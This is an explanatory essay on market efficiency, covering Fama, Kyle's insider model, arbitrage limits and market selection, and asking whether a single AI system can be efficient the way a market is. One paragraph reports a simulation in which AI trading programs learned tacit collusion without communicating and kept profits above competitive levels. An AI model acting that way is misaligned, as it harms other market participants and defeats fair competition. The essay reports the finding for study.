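# Can a single AI be as efficient as a market without competing traders?

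## What does it mean to call a market or an AI efficient?

In financial economics, a market is efficient if its prices already reflect the available information, so that nobody relying on that information can expect to profit by betting that a price is too high or too low. Economists apply the term mainly to heavily traded assets, such as the shares of large companies, because many traders are looking for wrong prices, and whoever finds one makes money by trading on it, which pushes the price towards the right one. Some writers on artificial intelligence apply the idea to a single, very capable AI system. They expect that a human who thinks such a system has made a mistake will usually be wrong. A single system has no competing traders, so whether this expectation holds depends on what traders contribute to a market's efficiency.

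### Why economists bet against the amateur

*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an uncle who enjoys Super Mario games, concludes that Nintendo will make a lot of money, and buys its shares at $14.81. He may well be right about the games, but the people who sold him the shares had also heard of Super Mario and preferred to have the $14.81. If only one hedge fund had once known about the games, it would have bought shares until the price reflected that knowledge.

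An economist can bet against the uncle without knowing anything about Nintendo, because even professional investors usually fail to beat the market. *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) found that 67% of actively managed funds investing in large US companies trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, compared with 79% in 2025. Fees explain part of the shortfall, and the publisher, S&P Dow Jones Indices, has an interest in the result because it makes money from indices like the S&P 500.

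Past success is also an unreliable guide to which funds will do well. If the ranking of funds were pure chance, 6.25% of those in the top half in 2021 would have stayed there in each of the next four years. Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, in *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, put the actual share for large-company funds at 4.5%. From 2023 to 2025, however, 49% of the top half stayed there, against 25% expected by chance. Skill could explain this, but so could three years that happened to favour the same kind of share. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves mention friends who made good money by foreseeing what the COVID lockdowns would do to stocks, so the bet against the uncle is likely, but not certain, to win.

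### The hypothesis in words and in symbols

The standard statement comes from the Chicago economist Eugene Fama. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information, and added at once that nobody could test so general a sentence. To make it testable he needed an assumption about the return that investors normally expect from a share, given its risk. Write p for today's price, p′ for the price one period later (with any dividends reinvested), r for the normal expected return and Φ for a stated body of information. The error of today's price is then

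x = p′ − (1 + r) · p

and the hypothesis is that

E[x | Φ] = 0.

Given everything in Φ, the expected error is zero. The price will usually turn out too high or too low, but knowing Φ doesn't help predict which.

It follows that any trading rule that uses only Φ to decide how much money to put into each share has zero expected gain above the normal return. The amounts are fixed before the errors occur, so the expected gain is the sum of each amount multiplied by that share's expected excess return. Each expected excess return is zero, so the sum is zero.

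The formula contains r, which nobody observes directly. If a strategy earns more than r, the prices may have been wrong, or r may have been too low for the risk the strategy carried. Fama accepted this ambiguity in order to have a theory that data could contradict at all.

The choice of Φ matters just as much, because it changes what the hypothesis claims. Fama sorted the tests of his day by what Φ contains. In the weak form, it contains only past prices; in the semi-strong form, all obviously public information, such as earnings announcements; and in the strong form, everything known to anyone, including company insiders. He judged that the first two forms stood up well and that there was limited evidence against the third. He called the full hypothesis "an extreme null hypothesis" and did not expect it to be literally true. Later work supports his caution about insiders. The economist John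 Cochrane points out in Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* that stock prices usually move a good deal when inside information becomes public, so the earlier price cannot have reflected all of it. A price can therefore be efficient relative to what the uncle knows but not relative to what the company's finance director knows.

Two observers with the same information can also differ in what they can work out from it. *A Computational View of Market Efficiency* (Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola, 2009) defines a market as efficient with respect to given resources, such as time or memory, if no strategy using only those resources can make a profit. In its model, a strategy with memory m bases each trade on the last m observations. Traders who play the best strategies of that kind change the market as they trade, and a trader with a longer memory can then make a bigger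 profit than in the original market. Removing the errors that one class of observer can see may therefore create errors that a better-equipped observer can find.

*Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) takes this argument further by proving that deciding whether a market will reach a given future state is, in the general case, PSPACE-complete. That places it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, and computer scientists conjecture that the time required grows exponentially with the size of the problem. On this account, past prices may well contain usable clues, and markets are efficient in practice because no participant can finish the calculation. However, the proof applies to the general case and does not rule out particular patterns that someone could compute with little computation.

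### Accuracy, fairness and allocation

An efficient price can be badly wrong. Suppose a drug company's shares stand at $100 the day before a regulator decides on its only product. The shares will go to $150 if the product is approved and $50 if it is refused, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The price is certain to be off by $50, but its expected error is zero, and as long as nobody knows the decision, the price is efficient relative to everyone. For the same reason, a crash does not refute the efficient market hypothesis. Cochrane calls it a classic mistake to infer that a market is inefficient because economists failed to foresee a crash, since the theory predicts that price movements will be unpredictable.

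Efficiency has no bearing on justice either. A company's shares can be efficiently priced while it treats its workers badly. Fama described the errors of an efficient market as a "fair game", which is a term from probability theory for a gamble with expected winnings of zero. Yudkowsky and Soares wish economists had chosen the term "inexploitable prices", because arguments about efficient markets so often turn into arguments about whether markets are wise.

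The Reserve Bank of Australia's survey *The Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2000) explains that economists chose the word "efficient" partly for its link with efficient resource allocation, meaning that capital and goods go where they are most useful. Fama's article opens with that ideal, in which accurate prices would guide firms on what to build and investors on what to own. But prices that reflect information do not guarantee that resources go to the right place. Cochrane notes that an informationally efficient market can still suffer economically wasteful runs and crashes, as long as nobody could have predicted them.

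### From prices to agents

Efficiency defined this way is a relation between an estimate and an observer, and the estimate doesn't have to be a price. Yudkowsky used this to extend the concept to agents in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI. An agent is efficient relative to an observer within a domain if the observer can't systematically predict any of its errors there. He distinguishes efficiency in what an agent believes from efficiency in what it does.

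An agent is epistemically efficient relative to an observer if the observer cannot predict any directional bias in the agent's estimates. If a is the agent's estimate, y the true value and Ω everything the observer knows, including a itself, the condition is E[a − y | Ω] = 0, which has the same form as Fama's. Yudkowsky's example is estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability in every field, could not give the exact figure, but it would be odd for a human to predict that the AI's estimate will be 10% too high. Yudkowsky argues that the AI could follow any reasoning that led the human to expect an overestimate, and use it to correct the estimate.

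"Direction" here means the direction of the average error, which can differ from that of the most frequent one. Someone who sells options, contracts that oblige the seller to pay if a price moves far enough, may collect a small sum in eleven months out of twelve and lose all of it in the twelfth. Yudkowsky compares this to "picking up pennies in front of a steamroller". The seller can correctly predict a gain in most months without having found any error in the options' price.

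An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to an observer if its strategy always does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy the observer can think of. Suppose someone claims that an AI built only to make paperclips would follow plan X, and a listener thinks plan Y would yield more paperclips. If the AI is instrumentally efficient relative to the listener, then either it will not follow X, or Y has a hidden flaw, or X is better than it looks. The listener cannot conclude that the AI will choose Y, since there may be a better plan Z that no human has thought of. Because efficiency is judged by the agent's own preferences, an instrumentally efficient agent may do things that are terrible for everyone else.

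A modern chess program is efficient relative to an ordinary player because he cannot recognise any mistakes it makes. If it makes a move that looks strange to him, he should conclude that the move is strong, or that the move he expected was weak. Efficiency depends on who is judging the moves. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, is efficient relative to nearly all human players, but not relative to the chess program Stockfish, which can find better moves than his.

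In the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky wrote that instrumentally efficient agents were unknown outside very limited domains. Perfect players of tic-tac-toe exist, but even the chess programs of the time, though far stronger than any human, were not so strong that every apparent blunder had to be a good move. He also noted that asset markets offer no precedent for instrumental efficiency. A market price estimates something and does not choose among plans. Nobody knows how to pay a market to design a nuclear reactor and be confident that no engineer could name a better design. The comparison with markets therefore supports, at most, a presumption about an AI's estimates, not about its actions, for which the only precedents come from games.

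### What a presumption needs

The presumption of efficiency puts the burden of proof on anyone who disagrees with a system. The observer assumes he is probably wrong unless he has strong reasons to think otherwise. People already act on this presumption with markets. According to Cochrane, accounting, regulation and law now routinely use asset prices as the best measure of value, and index funds owe much of their growth to the same belief.

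A good average record is not enough to justify this. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a chess opponent who is only moderately better than you and usually wins, but still makes some blunders that you correctly recognize. Similarly, a forecaster can be much more accurate than an observer and still make errors the observer can correct. A forecaster's average squared error equals the square of its bias plus the variance of its random errors. If a system's estimates are 4 points too high on average, and its random errors have a standard deviation of 3, its average squared error is 16 + 9 = 25. An observer with no bias and a standard deviation of 10 has an average squared error of 100, four times as large. But if the observer has noticed the system's bias, he can subtract 4 from each of its estimates and reduce the error to 9, which is better than using either his own forecasts or the system's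 uncorrected ones.

An AI could be immensely useful or dangerous while making plenty of predictable errors. One commenter on the Arbital entry objected on these grounds that few arguments about superintelligence rest on epistemic efficiency, and that neither the safety problem nor the economic value of AI changes in kind once a system is "smarter in every way". A defender of the concept conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs. The objection is sound, but presuming that a system is efficient still determines whether a person who believes he has found a flaw in its estimate or plan should act on that belief.

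A market can be called efficient because anyone who spots a predictable error in a heavily traded price can profit by trading on it, and those trades remove the error. Timmermann and Granger (2002), in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting*, observe that testing market efficiency closely resembles testing whether a forecast makes the best use of given information, except that forecasters who trade on a pattern change the prices they are forecasting. A stable pattern therefore disappears once enough investors have discovered it.

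An organisation can be large and expert without having this mechanism, as Yudkowsky's remarks on corporations show. A company's share price often jumps when it dismisses a chief executive whose failings many investors had recognised for years. Those investors could trade the shares, which made the price hard to beat, but none of them could profit by correcting the company's decision to keep the executive, so the mistake lasted.

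A single trained AI system is like the company in this respect. Its developers automatically adjust a very large number of internal parameters until the outputs score well on examples or tasks. If an outsider later discovers that the system overestimates some class of quantities, the discovery doesn't change its next estimate. He can exploit the error repeatedly until the developers retrain the system or it corrects itself. Any reason to presume that such a system is efficient must therefore come from something other than the trading that corrects market prices.

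Competition gives a market four things that a single AI would have to replace or do without. Averaging combines many judgements, so errors in different directions partly cancel. Arbitrage is the trade against a wrong price that moves it towards the right one. Selection shifts money, and with it influence over prices, away from traders who predict badly. As rough evidence of this, Ganti and colleagues found that 23% of US equity funds in the worst-performing quarter over one five-year period had merged or closed by the end of the next, compared with 10% of those in the best quarter. Entry brings in traders with ideas that nobody in the market held before. This addresses a condition that Yudkowsky places on epistemic efficiency. If an observer can consider the true hypothesis and the agent cannot, the observer will sometimes predict better, however well the agent reasons about the hypotheses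 it can consider.

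## How do many traders make a price hard to beat?

Thousands of traders can set a better price than one person's estimate through averaging and arbitrage. Averaging works well only if the traders' errors are largely independent, while arbitrage may need only one trader who is right.

### Averaging and shared mistakes

Suppose N people estimate the same quantity. Each person's error is zero on average and has variance s², and the errors of any two people have correlation r, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. The variance of the sum of the errors contains N terms of s², one for each person, and N(N − 1) terms of r·s², one for each ordered pair. Taking the mean divides the sum by N and its variance by N², so the variance of the mean error is

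[N·s² + N(N − 1)·r·s²] / N² = s²(r + (1 − r)/N).

As more people join, (1 − r)/N shrinks towards zero, but r doesn't change. If r is positive, each error behaves like the sum of a mistake everyone shares, with variance r·s², and a private mistake, with variance (1 − r)·s². Averaging cancels the private mistakes but not the shared one.

The effective number of forecasters is the number of people with independent errors whose average would be just as accurate. Setting s²/n equal to the variance above gives

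n = N/(1 + (N − 1)r).

If 100 analysts forecast a company's profit with independent errors, each with a standard deviation of $10 million, their effective number is 100 and the error of their average forecast has a standard deviation of $1 million. If the correlation between their errors is 0.2, the effective number falls to 100/20.8, or about 4.8, and the standard deviation of the average's error rises to about $4.6 million. Adding 900 similar analysts would raise the effective number only to 4.98, and no group with this correlation can exceed 1/r, which is 5. Analysts who read the same company reports and learned the same methods could easily have errors this correlated. The same formula applies to a group of AI models once somebody has measured the correlation between their errors.

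A more accurate average can still be inefficient. If all 100 analysts have missed the news that the company has lost its largest customer, an outsider who knows this can predict that their average will be too high. Adding a million more analysts who also missed the news wouldn't change that.

### How one trader can correct a price

Suppose a company's shares trade at $22 because most investors have treated a one-off tax refund as if it would arrive every year. Without that mistake, the shares would trade at $20. A trader who reads the accounts closely notices the mistake and sells the shares short, meaning she borrows shares from an owner, sells them and plans to buy them back later at a lower price. Her sales fill the highest-priced buy orders, so the price falls. At $21.50, she can still expect to gain $1.50 on each additional share she sells, so she has a reason to continue. When the next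 accounts show no refund, the investors who still expected one stop paying the higher price. She then buys the shares back, returns them to their owner and keeps the difference.

If 99 people had said $22 and one had said $20, the average would have been $21.98. In a market, the one who is right can push the price further towards $20, because she can keep selling for as long as anyone will pay more than that. The larger the error, the more each sale earns her. *How low-cost AI universal approximators reshape market efficiency* (Barucca and Morone, 2025) describes this as the way traders' judgements, and the information behind them, get into prices. Most traders don't have to be right, or even competent, but the one who is right must have enough money to trade against everyone who still believes in $22, and to cover her losses if the price rises before it falls.

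She also has a reason to stop early. Suppose that every 1,000 shares she sells lower the price by 10 cents, and that she receives the final price for all of them. Selling 20,000 shares would bring the price to $20 and leave her no profit. Selling 10,000 would bring it to $21 and earn her $1 a share, or $10,000, which is the most she can make. A lone trader who sees the whole error therefore corrects only half of it.

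### One informed trader, and then several

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, showed that the same half appears when the rest of the market knows that somebody may be better informed. His one-period model has three kinds of participants:

- An insider knows the final value v of a share. To everyone else, v is normally distributed with mean p₀ and variance Σ₀.
- Noise traders buy or sell for reasons unrelated to the share's value, such as a need for cash. Their total order u is normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ².
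- Market makers take the other side of all orders. They see only the total, y = x + u, where x is the insider's order, and competition among them forces them to set the price at their best estimate of v given y.

Suppose the market makers use the rule p = p₀ + λy, where λ measures how far one extra share moves the price. The noise traders' order is zero on average, so the insider expects a profit of (v − p₀ − λx)·x. This is largest when

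x = (v − p₀)/(2λ).

His order then moves the price by λx, half the distance from p₀ to v. The market makers know he trades this way, and their rule estimates v correctly only if λ = ½√(Σ₀/σ²). When they make full use of the information they have, the fraction of the variance that the price removes equals the fraction of the distance to v that it covers on average. Here that fraction is one half, so the variance of v given the price is Σ₀/2 after trading.

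For example, suppose p₀ is $100, v has a standard deviation of $10, and the noise traders' order has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. Then λ is half a cent per share. If the share is really worth $110, the insider buys 1,000 shares, the price rises to $105 on average, and he expects to make $5,000 at the noise traders' expense, since the market makers break even. The $105 price is therefore efficient relative to the market makers but not relative to the insider. If the noise traders doubled their orders, the insider would double his own and earn twice as much, but the price would be exactly as informative as before.

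Now suppose that N traders all know v. Each chooses his order taking the orders of the others as given, and the best order for each is (v − p₀)/((N + 1)λ). Together they move the price N/(N + 1) of the way, and the remaining variance is Σ₀/(N + 1). Dridi and Germain (2000), in *Noise and Competition in Strategic Oligopoly*, derive the profits as well, which come to √(Σ₀σ²)·√N/(N + 1) for the whole group. With the numbers above, the results are:

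| Informed traders | Share of initial variance left | Average price if the share is worth $110 | Expected profit of the group | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $105.00 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 4 | 1/5 | $108.00 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| 9 | 1/10 | $109.00 | $3,000 | $333 |
| 99 | 1/100 | $109.90 | $995 | $10 |

The price improves because when each informed trader decides whether to buy another share, he cares that buying it raises the price he pays, but not that it raises the price his rivals pay. Averaging plays no part in the improvement, because the informed traders all know the same thing and pooling their opinions would add no information.

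When traders' knowledge is imperfect, a market can make less use of it than someone who pooled it. Dridi and Germain also model traders who each see v with an independent error. If the variance of that error equals the initial variance of v, their formula implies that a market with nine traders leaves a quarter of the initial variance, while pooling all nine signals would leave a tenth.

### What happens when trading is repeated

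When Kyle's model has repeated auctions, the insider can better conceal his information by spreading his orders over time, which makes them hard to distinguish from noise. His information enters the price gradually. As the auctions become continuous, it enters at a constant rate, and the price reaches v only at the end of trading.

Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, modeled several competing insiders with the same information and found that they reveal most of it very quickly. As the time between auctions approaches zero, they reveal all of it at once. Their later article, *Risk aversion, imperfect competition, and long-lived information* (1994), explains that two insiders are enough for this, because each hurries to trade before the other's orders give the information away. It also shows that even a lone insider trades much faster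 if he dislikes risk, because waiting exposes him to uncertain future prices.

Competition between insiders does not always make the price more informative. Vives (2009), in *Price and information dynamics in financial markets*, reviews a model by Foster and Viswanathan in which each insider knows something different. An insider who trades aggressively reveals more to his rivals than to the market makers, so each insider holds back, hoping that the others will reveal their information first. Vives notes that in the continuous-time version by Back, Cao and Willard, after a certain date the price would have been more informative with a single insider than with several competing ones. The original model has separate rounds of trading, and for decades nobody had proved that it has an equilibrium. Choi and Larsen (2026), in *Existence and convergence of discrete-time Kyle models with multiple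 insiders*, proved that it does and that this equilibrium approaches the continuous-time one as the rounds become more frequent.

Informed traders may also learn not to compete. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which the informed traders were programs that learned by trial and error. The programs kept their profits above the competitive level without agreement or communication, and prices became less efficient. The paper identifies two mechanisms, including a price-trigger strategy in which traders hold back as long as they infer from prices that the others are holding back too. Although the result comes from simulations, it shows that the number of traders alone does not establish how strongly they compete.

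The insider in Kyle's model leaves half the variance of v unresolved by the price because he earns money from what others do not know. A forecaster who knows v and is paid only for the accuracy of his estimate has no reason to hide it. His best policy is to report v immediately, which leaves no variance even though he has no rivals. Competition among informed traders corrects a problem that comes from paying people through trading profits, so an AI system that only has to give accurate estimates does not need that competition. A system that learned to maximise trading profits would need it as much as a human insider does.

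### Who pays for the correction?

With 99 informed traders the price is almost perfect, but the table of profits shows that each of them expects to earn only $10. If researching v costs $1,000, nobody will want to be one of the 99. Four traders would just recover their costs, and a fifth would reduce each trader's expected profit to $745, less than the research costs. So only four traders do the research, and the price leaves 20% of the initial variance in v unresolved.

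Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz made the general argument in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), with a different model in which traders are too small to affect the price individually. If prices already reflected all information, nobody could profit from gathering it, so nobody would pay to gather it, and prices could not come to reflect it. Prices must therefore contain enough error for people to profit from looking for it. A market can then be efficient relative to someone who has done no research, but not relative to someone who has, unless his gains only cover the cost of his research.

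Traders have to pay for analysis as well as data. Barucca and Morone point out that a trader must also find a model that turns the data into good predictions. They hypothesise that cheap AI will push markets towards efficiency by lowering this cost, but they do not measure the effect. They also observe that an efficient market allows uninformed investors to hold a bit of everything and stop analysing, even though the market became efficient through people's analysis. Similarly, many errors in an AI system's output may survive because finding them isn't worth anyone's effort.

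### When a known error survives

An arbitrageur may know that a price is wrong and still be unable to correct it. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny pointed out in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997) that professional arbitrageurs mostly trade with other people's money. Suppose a fund with $10 million from its clients sells short one million of the shares that trade at $22 and are worth $20. Growing enthusiasm for the company then pushes the price up to $26. The fund has lost $4 million on paper, although the expected gain on a new short sale has risen from $2 to $6 a share. The clients can't tell whether the manager is unlucky or wrong, and some of them withdraw their money. To repay them, he has to buy shares back, which pushes the price still higher. Arbitrage can therefore be weakest when prices are furthest from their correct values.

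Some markets offer no way to bet against a price. Yudkowsky's example is a town called Boomville, where 10,000 houses are for sale. Some 20,000 buyers believe that house prices can only rise, while 10,000 hedge fund managers expect them to fall. The optimists bid against each other until half of them drop out. The managers can refuse to buy, but they cannot borrow a particular house, sell it and return an identical one later, so their opinion has almost no effect on the price. If a house were underpriced, however, any of the managers could push its price up by bidding for it.

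As a result, when the market misprices houses, it mostly prices them too high. Yudkowsky calls such a market inefficient but inexploitable, because an outsider can predict that prices will fall but can't profit from the prediction unless he already owns a house to sell. A non-expert who thinks a house in Boomville is too expensive may well be right, but one who thinks he has found a bargain has to explain why nobody else has bought it. It can therefore be reasonable to presume that the market doesn't underprice houses, even when it may overprice them.

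Fees and betting limits can have a similar effect. During the 2016 US presidential election, the prediction market PredictIt gave Hillary Clinton a 60% chance of winning, while the larger betting exchange BetFair gave her 80%. Anyone who could have bought a Clinton contract on PredictIt for 60 cents and a Trump contract on BetFair for 20 cents would have paid 80 cents to collect a dollar whichever candidate won. Yudkowsky looked into buying the Clinton contracts and found that PredictIt charged 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals, and allowed no more than $850 per contract. After fees and taxes, he could expect to make little more than $30, so nobody had much reason to correct the difference between the two prices.

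### When the traders make the same mistake

Arbitrage needs only one trader who is right and has enough money to outweigh the rest. Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams tested small markets where nobody lacked information. In one design from their *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (1988), participants traded a share over 15 periods. At the end of each period it paid 0, 8, 28 or 60 cents, each equally likely, and after the last payment it was worthless. The average payment was 24 cents, so the share was worth $3.60 at the start and 24 cents less after each period. The participants knew the rules and could work out this value.

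In 14 of 22 experiments, prices rose far above the value of the remaining payments, then collapsed towards the end. These bubbles became less common when the participants had taken part before, but did not disappear.

The experimenters linked the bubbles to the participants' expectation that prices would keep rising. If most participants share that expectation, their errors are strongly correlated, and the effective number of forecasters is much smaller than the number of participants. Some buyers may have known what the share was worth and hoped to sell it to somebody else before the crash. Participants could not sell short, so anyone who thought the price too high could only sell the shares he already held. Whether buyers were mistaken or speculating, an outsider with a list of the expected payments could have predicted that the price would fall.

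These markets were small and the stakes were modest, so they provide little evidence about how often the shares of large companies are overpriced. But they show that informed traders who are free to trade with each other don't always produce an efficient price. Real markets may gradually correct errors that all the existing traders share, because traders who lose money go broke and new ones enter.

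### Comparing an AI with real markets

The presumption that a price is efficient rests mainly on arbitrage. It is strong where somebody is likely to recognise an error, can bet against it, has the money to wait until the price moves, and expects to earn more than the search and the trade will cost. The shares of a large company come close to meeting these conditions for errors that an amateur could find, because many professionals look for the same errors with more money and better information. In Boomville, nobody can bet against overpriced houses, and on PredictIt, traders could not expect to earn more than the search and the trade would cost. More traders make it more likely that one of them will notice a given mistake, but additional traders add little if they all read the same reports and use the same methods.

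A single AI should therefore be compared with real markets as well as with a perfect one. An AI that estimates house prices may have a predictable bias of 2%, which no arbitrageur will remove. But if optimists have pushed prices in a town 20% above what the houses will sell for in two years, the AI's estimates of that future price would still be much harder to improve on than the market's. The same bias would matter much more for the shares of a large company, because traders looking for a 2% profit have already had the chance to correct an error of that size in the market price.

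## Can one learner discard its bad ideas as a market ruins losing traders?

Traders who predict badly lose money and, with it, influence over prices, so prices should become more accurate over time even if no trader changes their mind. Blume and Easley (2008) call this the market selection hypothesis in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*. A single learner could copy the process by holding many hypotheses and giving less weight to those that predict badly. This is worth doing only if selection works, and in real markets it often works poorly.

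### From surviving firms to surviving traders

The argument began with firms, which economists assumed maximise profits. Critics replied that managers lack the information and tools to do so. Armen Alchian answered in 1950 that firms survive by being profitable relative to their competitors, whether through skill or luck. Milton Friedman wrote in 1953 that a business that behaves consistently with maximising returns will prosper and expand, while any other "will tend to lose resources". If so, economists could predict an industry's behaviour as if every manager had done the calculations.

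Paul Cootner applied the idea to asset prices in 1964. He argued that if some traders consistently forecast better than average, they would accumulate wealth and their forecasts would influence prices more, moving prices closer to true values. Tjalling Koopmans had already objected to the version about firms in 1957. He wrote that if economists believe in profit maximisation because of natural selection, they should build their theories on selection itself, because it leads to maximisation only in certain circumstances. For decades nobody worked out what those circumstances were for traders.

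### When the accurate traders end up with the money

Blume and Easley's first result, from 1992, was mixed. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) summarises it as showing that if all traders follow the same savings rule, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth will eventually own everything, but if nobody maximises this, the richest traders need not be the most accurate. A trader with good forecasts will still be ruined by his first loss if he stakes his whole fortune on every favourable bet.

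Later work by Sandroni and by Blume and Easley found conditions under which attitudes to risk stop mattering. Traders must be equally patient and able to bet on every possible outcome (a complete market), and the total supply of goods must stay within fixed bounds. If these conditions hold and at least one trader has correct beliefs, prices converge to what they would be if every trader did.

Patience matters because a trader who saves more has more to bet with later. Let ρ(s) be the true probability of outcome s, q(s) the probability a trader gives it, and β his discount factor, the value he places on consumption next period relative to consumption now. The inaccuracy of his beliefs is

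I = Σ ρ(s) · ln[ρ(s)/q(s)],

which is zero if his beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. His survival index is ln β − I, and anyone whose index is lower than another trader's eventually loses practically everything.

Suppose an event happens half the time. Anna correctly believes this and has a discount factor of 0.95. Ben believes it happens 60% of the time, but his discount factor is 0.98. Anna's index is −0.051. Ben's is about −0.041, with roughly half from his impatience and half from his mistake. Because Ben's index is higher, he ends up with the money, and a contract that pays $1 if the event happens will trade at about 60 cents, when it should cost 50.

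Selection can also fail because traders have no way to bet on what they know. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that the hypothesis fails in incomplete markets. In an example from their later survey, an asset always doubles an investor's money, but an optimist believes it triples the money, so he saves more than an investor who knows the truth. They start with equal wealth, and after ten periods the accurate investor owns less than 2% of their combined wealth. As with the overpriced houses in Boomville, no contract lets anyone bet against the optimist. In a more elaborate version of the example, adding contracts for such bets reverses the outcome.

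Massari (2013), in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, gave a counterexample to one of the 2006 theorems, on traders who learn and differ in patience. Kogan, Ross and colleagues, in a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, found that selection works if either the economy's resources or traders' relative risk aversion is bounded, but that the result cannot be extended much further. They also distinguish survival from influence on prices, since their own 2006 article had shown that irrational traders can still affect prices noticeably after their share of total wealth has become negligible.

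Even where selection works, it may be too slow to be useful. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, calibrated a model in which all investors have the same preferences but some are wrong about how fast the economy grows, and found the process "excessively slow". As a rough illustration, suppose annual share returns are normally distributed with a mean of 6% and a standard deviation of 20%, and an investor believes the mean is 8%. He and an equally patient investor with correct beliefs start with equal wealth, and both maximise expected log wealth. His log wealth will fall behind hers by an average of 0.02²/(2 × 0.2²), or 0.005, a year. At that rate, it will typically take about 139 years for him to have half as much wealth as she does. Even then, he would have more than one chance in four of being richer than her through luck.

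Yan also found that slight differences in preferences can allow an investor with badly wrong beliefs to dominate the market. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) presents a model in which poor reasoners can also survive, depending on how they and other traders affect each other and on differences in the frictions the two groups face. Massari's *Market selection in large economies* (2019) finds that with a continuum of traders, selection can favour the lucky over the skilled, yet prices still become efficient.

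### One round of betting

A learner can select among its hypotheses without these complications, because its designer decides how they gain and lose weight. The rule for changing the weights comes from John Kelly's 1956 betting formula, which maximises the expected logarithm of the bettor's wealth. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and costs m. A bettor who thinks the event has probability p, where p is greater than m, should spend a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of his wealth on the contract. If p is less than m, he should spend (m − p)/m of it on the opposite contract, which costs 1 − m.

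Suppose Carla gives an event a probability of 0.8, David gives it 0.5, and each has $50. At a price of 65 cents, Carla spends 0.15/0.35 of her money, or $21.43, which buys about 33 contracts. David spends 0.15/0.65 of his, or $11.54, on the opposite side at 35 cents, which also buys about 33. Their orders match, so the market price is 65 cents, which is also the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth. If the event happens, Carla has $61.54 and David has $38.46, so if they bet again with the same beliefs, the price will be 68.5 cents.

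A single program can replace the two bettors by considering two hypotheses, that the event's probability is 0.8 and that it is 0.5. If it gives each a weight of 0.5, its forecast is 0.65. After the event happens, the program updates the weights using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. It multiplies each weight by the event's probability under that hypothesis and divides by the forecast. The first weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8/0.65, or 0.615, and the second becomes 0.385. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, proved that the bettors' and the program's calculations always agree, whatever the number of bettors and whether or not the event happens.

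They also simulated 100 Kelly bettors, each with a fixed belief chosen at random. After an event happened in 10 of 15 rounds, the wealthiest bettors were those who believed its probability was near two thirds, and over 150 rounds the price closely followed the observed frequency. Since no bettor's belief changed, all the learning came from the transfer of money between them, which a program can store as a column of numbers.

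### How close selection comes to the best hypothesis

The same arithmetic gives a guarantee. A forecaster's log loss on a question is −ln of the probability it gave to what actually happened, so a confident mistake costs a great deal. Let L be the market's total log loss after any number of rounds, and Lᵢ that of trader i. In each round, a trader's share of the wealth is multiplied by the probability he gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability the market gave it. If N traders begin with equal wealth, trader i therefore ends with a share of

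(1/N) · e^(L − Lᵢ).

No share can exceed 1, so

L ≤ Lᵢ + ln N.

This holds for every trader, including the one who turns out to be best, and for every sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent chose to make the market do badly.

With 1,000 traders, ln N is about 6.9, so over 10,000 forecasts the market's average loss can exceed the best trader's by at most 0.0007. Doubling the number of traders raises the limit on the total difference by only 0.69.

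The guarantee for a real market depends on people behaving as Beygelzimer and colleagues assume, with everyone following Kelly's formula and ignoring their own effect on the price. If the best forecaster bets in some other way, a Kelly bettor with a worse record may take his money. Over-optimistic traders can also gain influence by saving more than others. Neither problem arises when a single learner applies Bayes' rule to its hypotheses, so it can do better than a real market at discarding bad ideas.

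### When no hypothesis is right

The guarantee compares the learner with its best hypothesis, and even that hypothesis may be wrong. Suppose an event happens 90% of the time, but the learner's only hypotheses give it a probability of 0.5 or 0.7. If the event happens in 18 of the first 20 rounds, the 0.7 hypothesis will have more than 99% of the weight. The forecast will settle at 0.7 regardless of how much more evidence arrives.

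A newcomer who knows the true frequency can buy contracts from this learner at 70 cents and expect to gain 20 cents on each. In an open market, her growing wealth would move the price toward the true frequency. If she started with 1% of the wealth and followed Kelly's formula, she would own about half of it after 40 rounds, and the price would be about 80 cents. But if the learner can't add new hypotheses to its list, her winnings don't affect its forecasts, and she can exploit the same error forever.

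Several wrong hypotheses don't necessarily balance each other. Suppose the true frequency is 50% and two equally wealthy traders believe it is 40% and 60%. The price starts at the right level, but any run of luck makes one trader richer and moves the price towards his belief. Because the traders are equally wrong, nothing systematically restores the balance. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) showed that in such cases the price never settles and keeps returning close to each extreme belief. It concluded that a market whose traders do not learn can be no better informed than its fittest trader.

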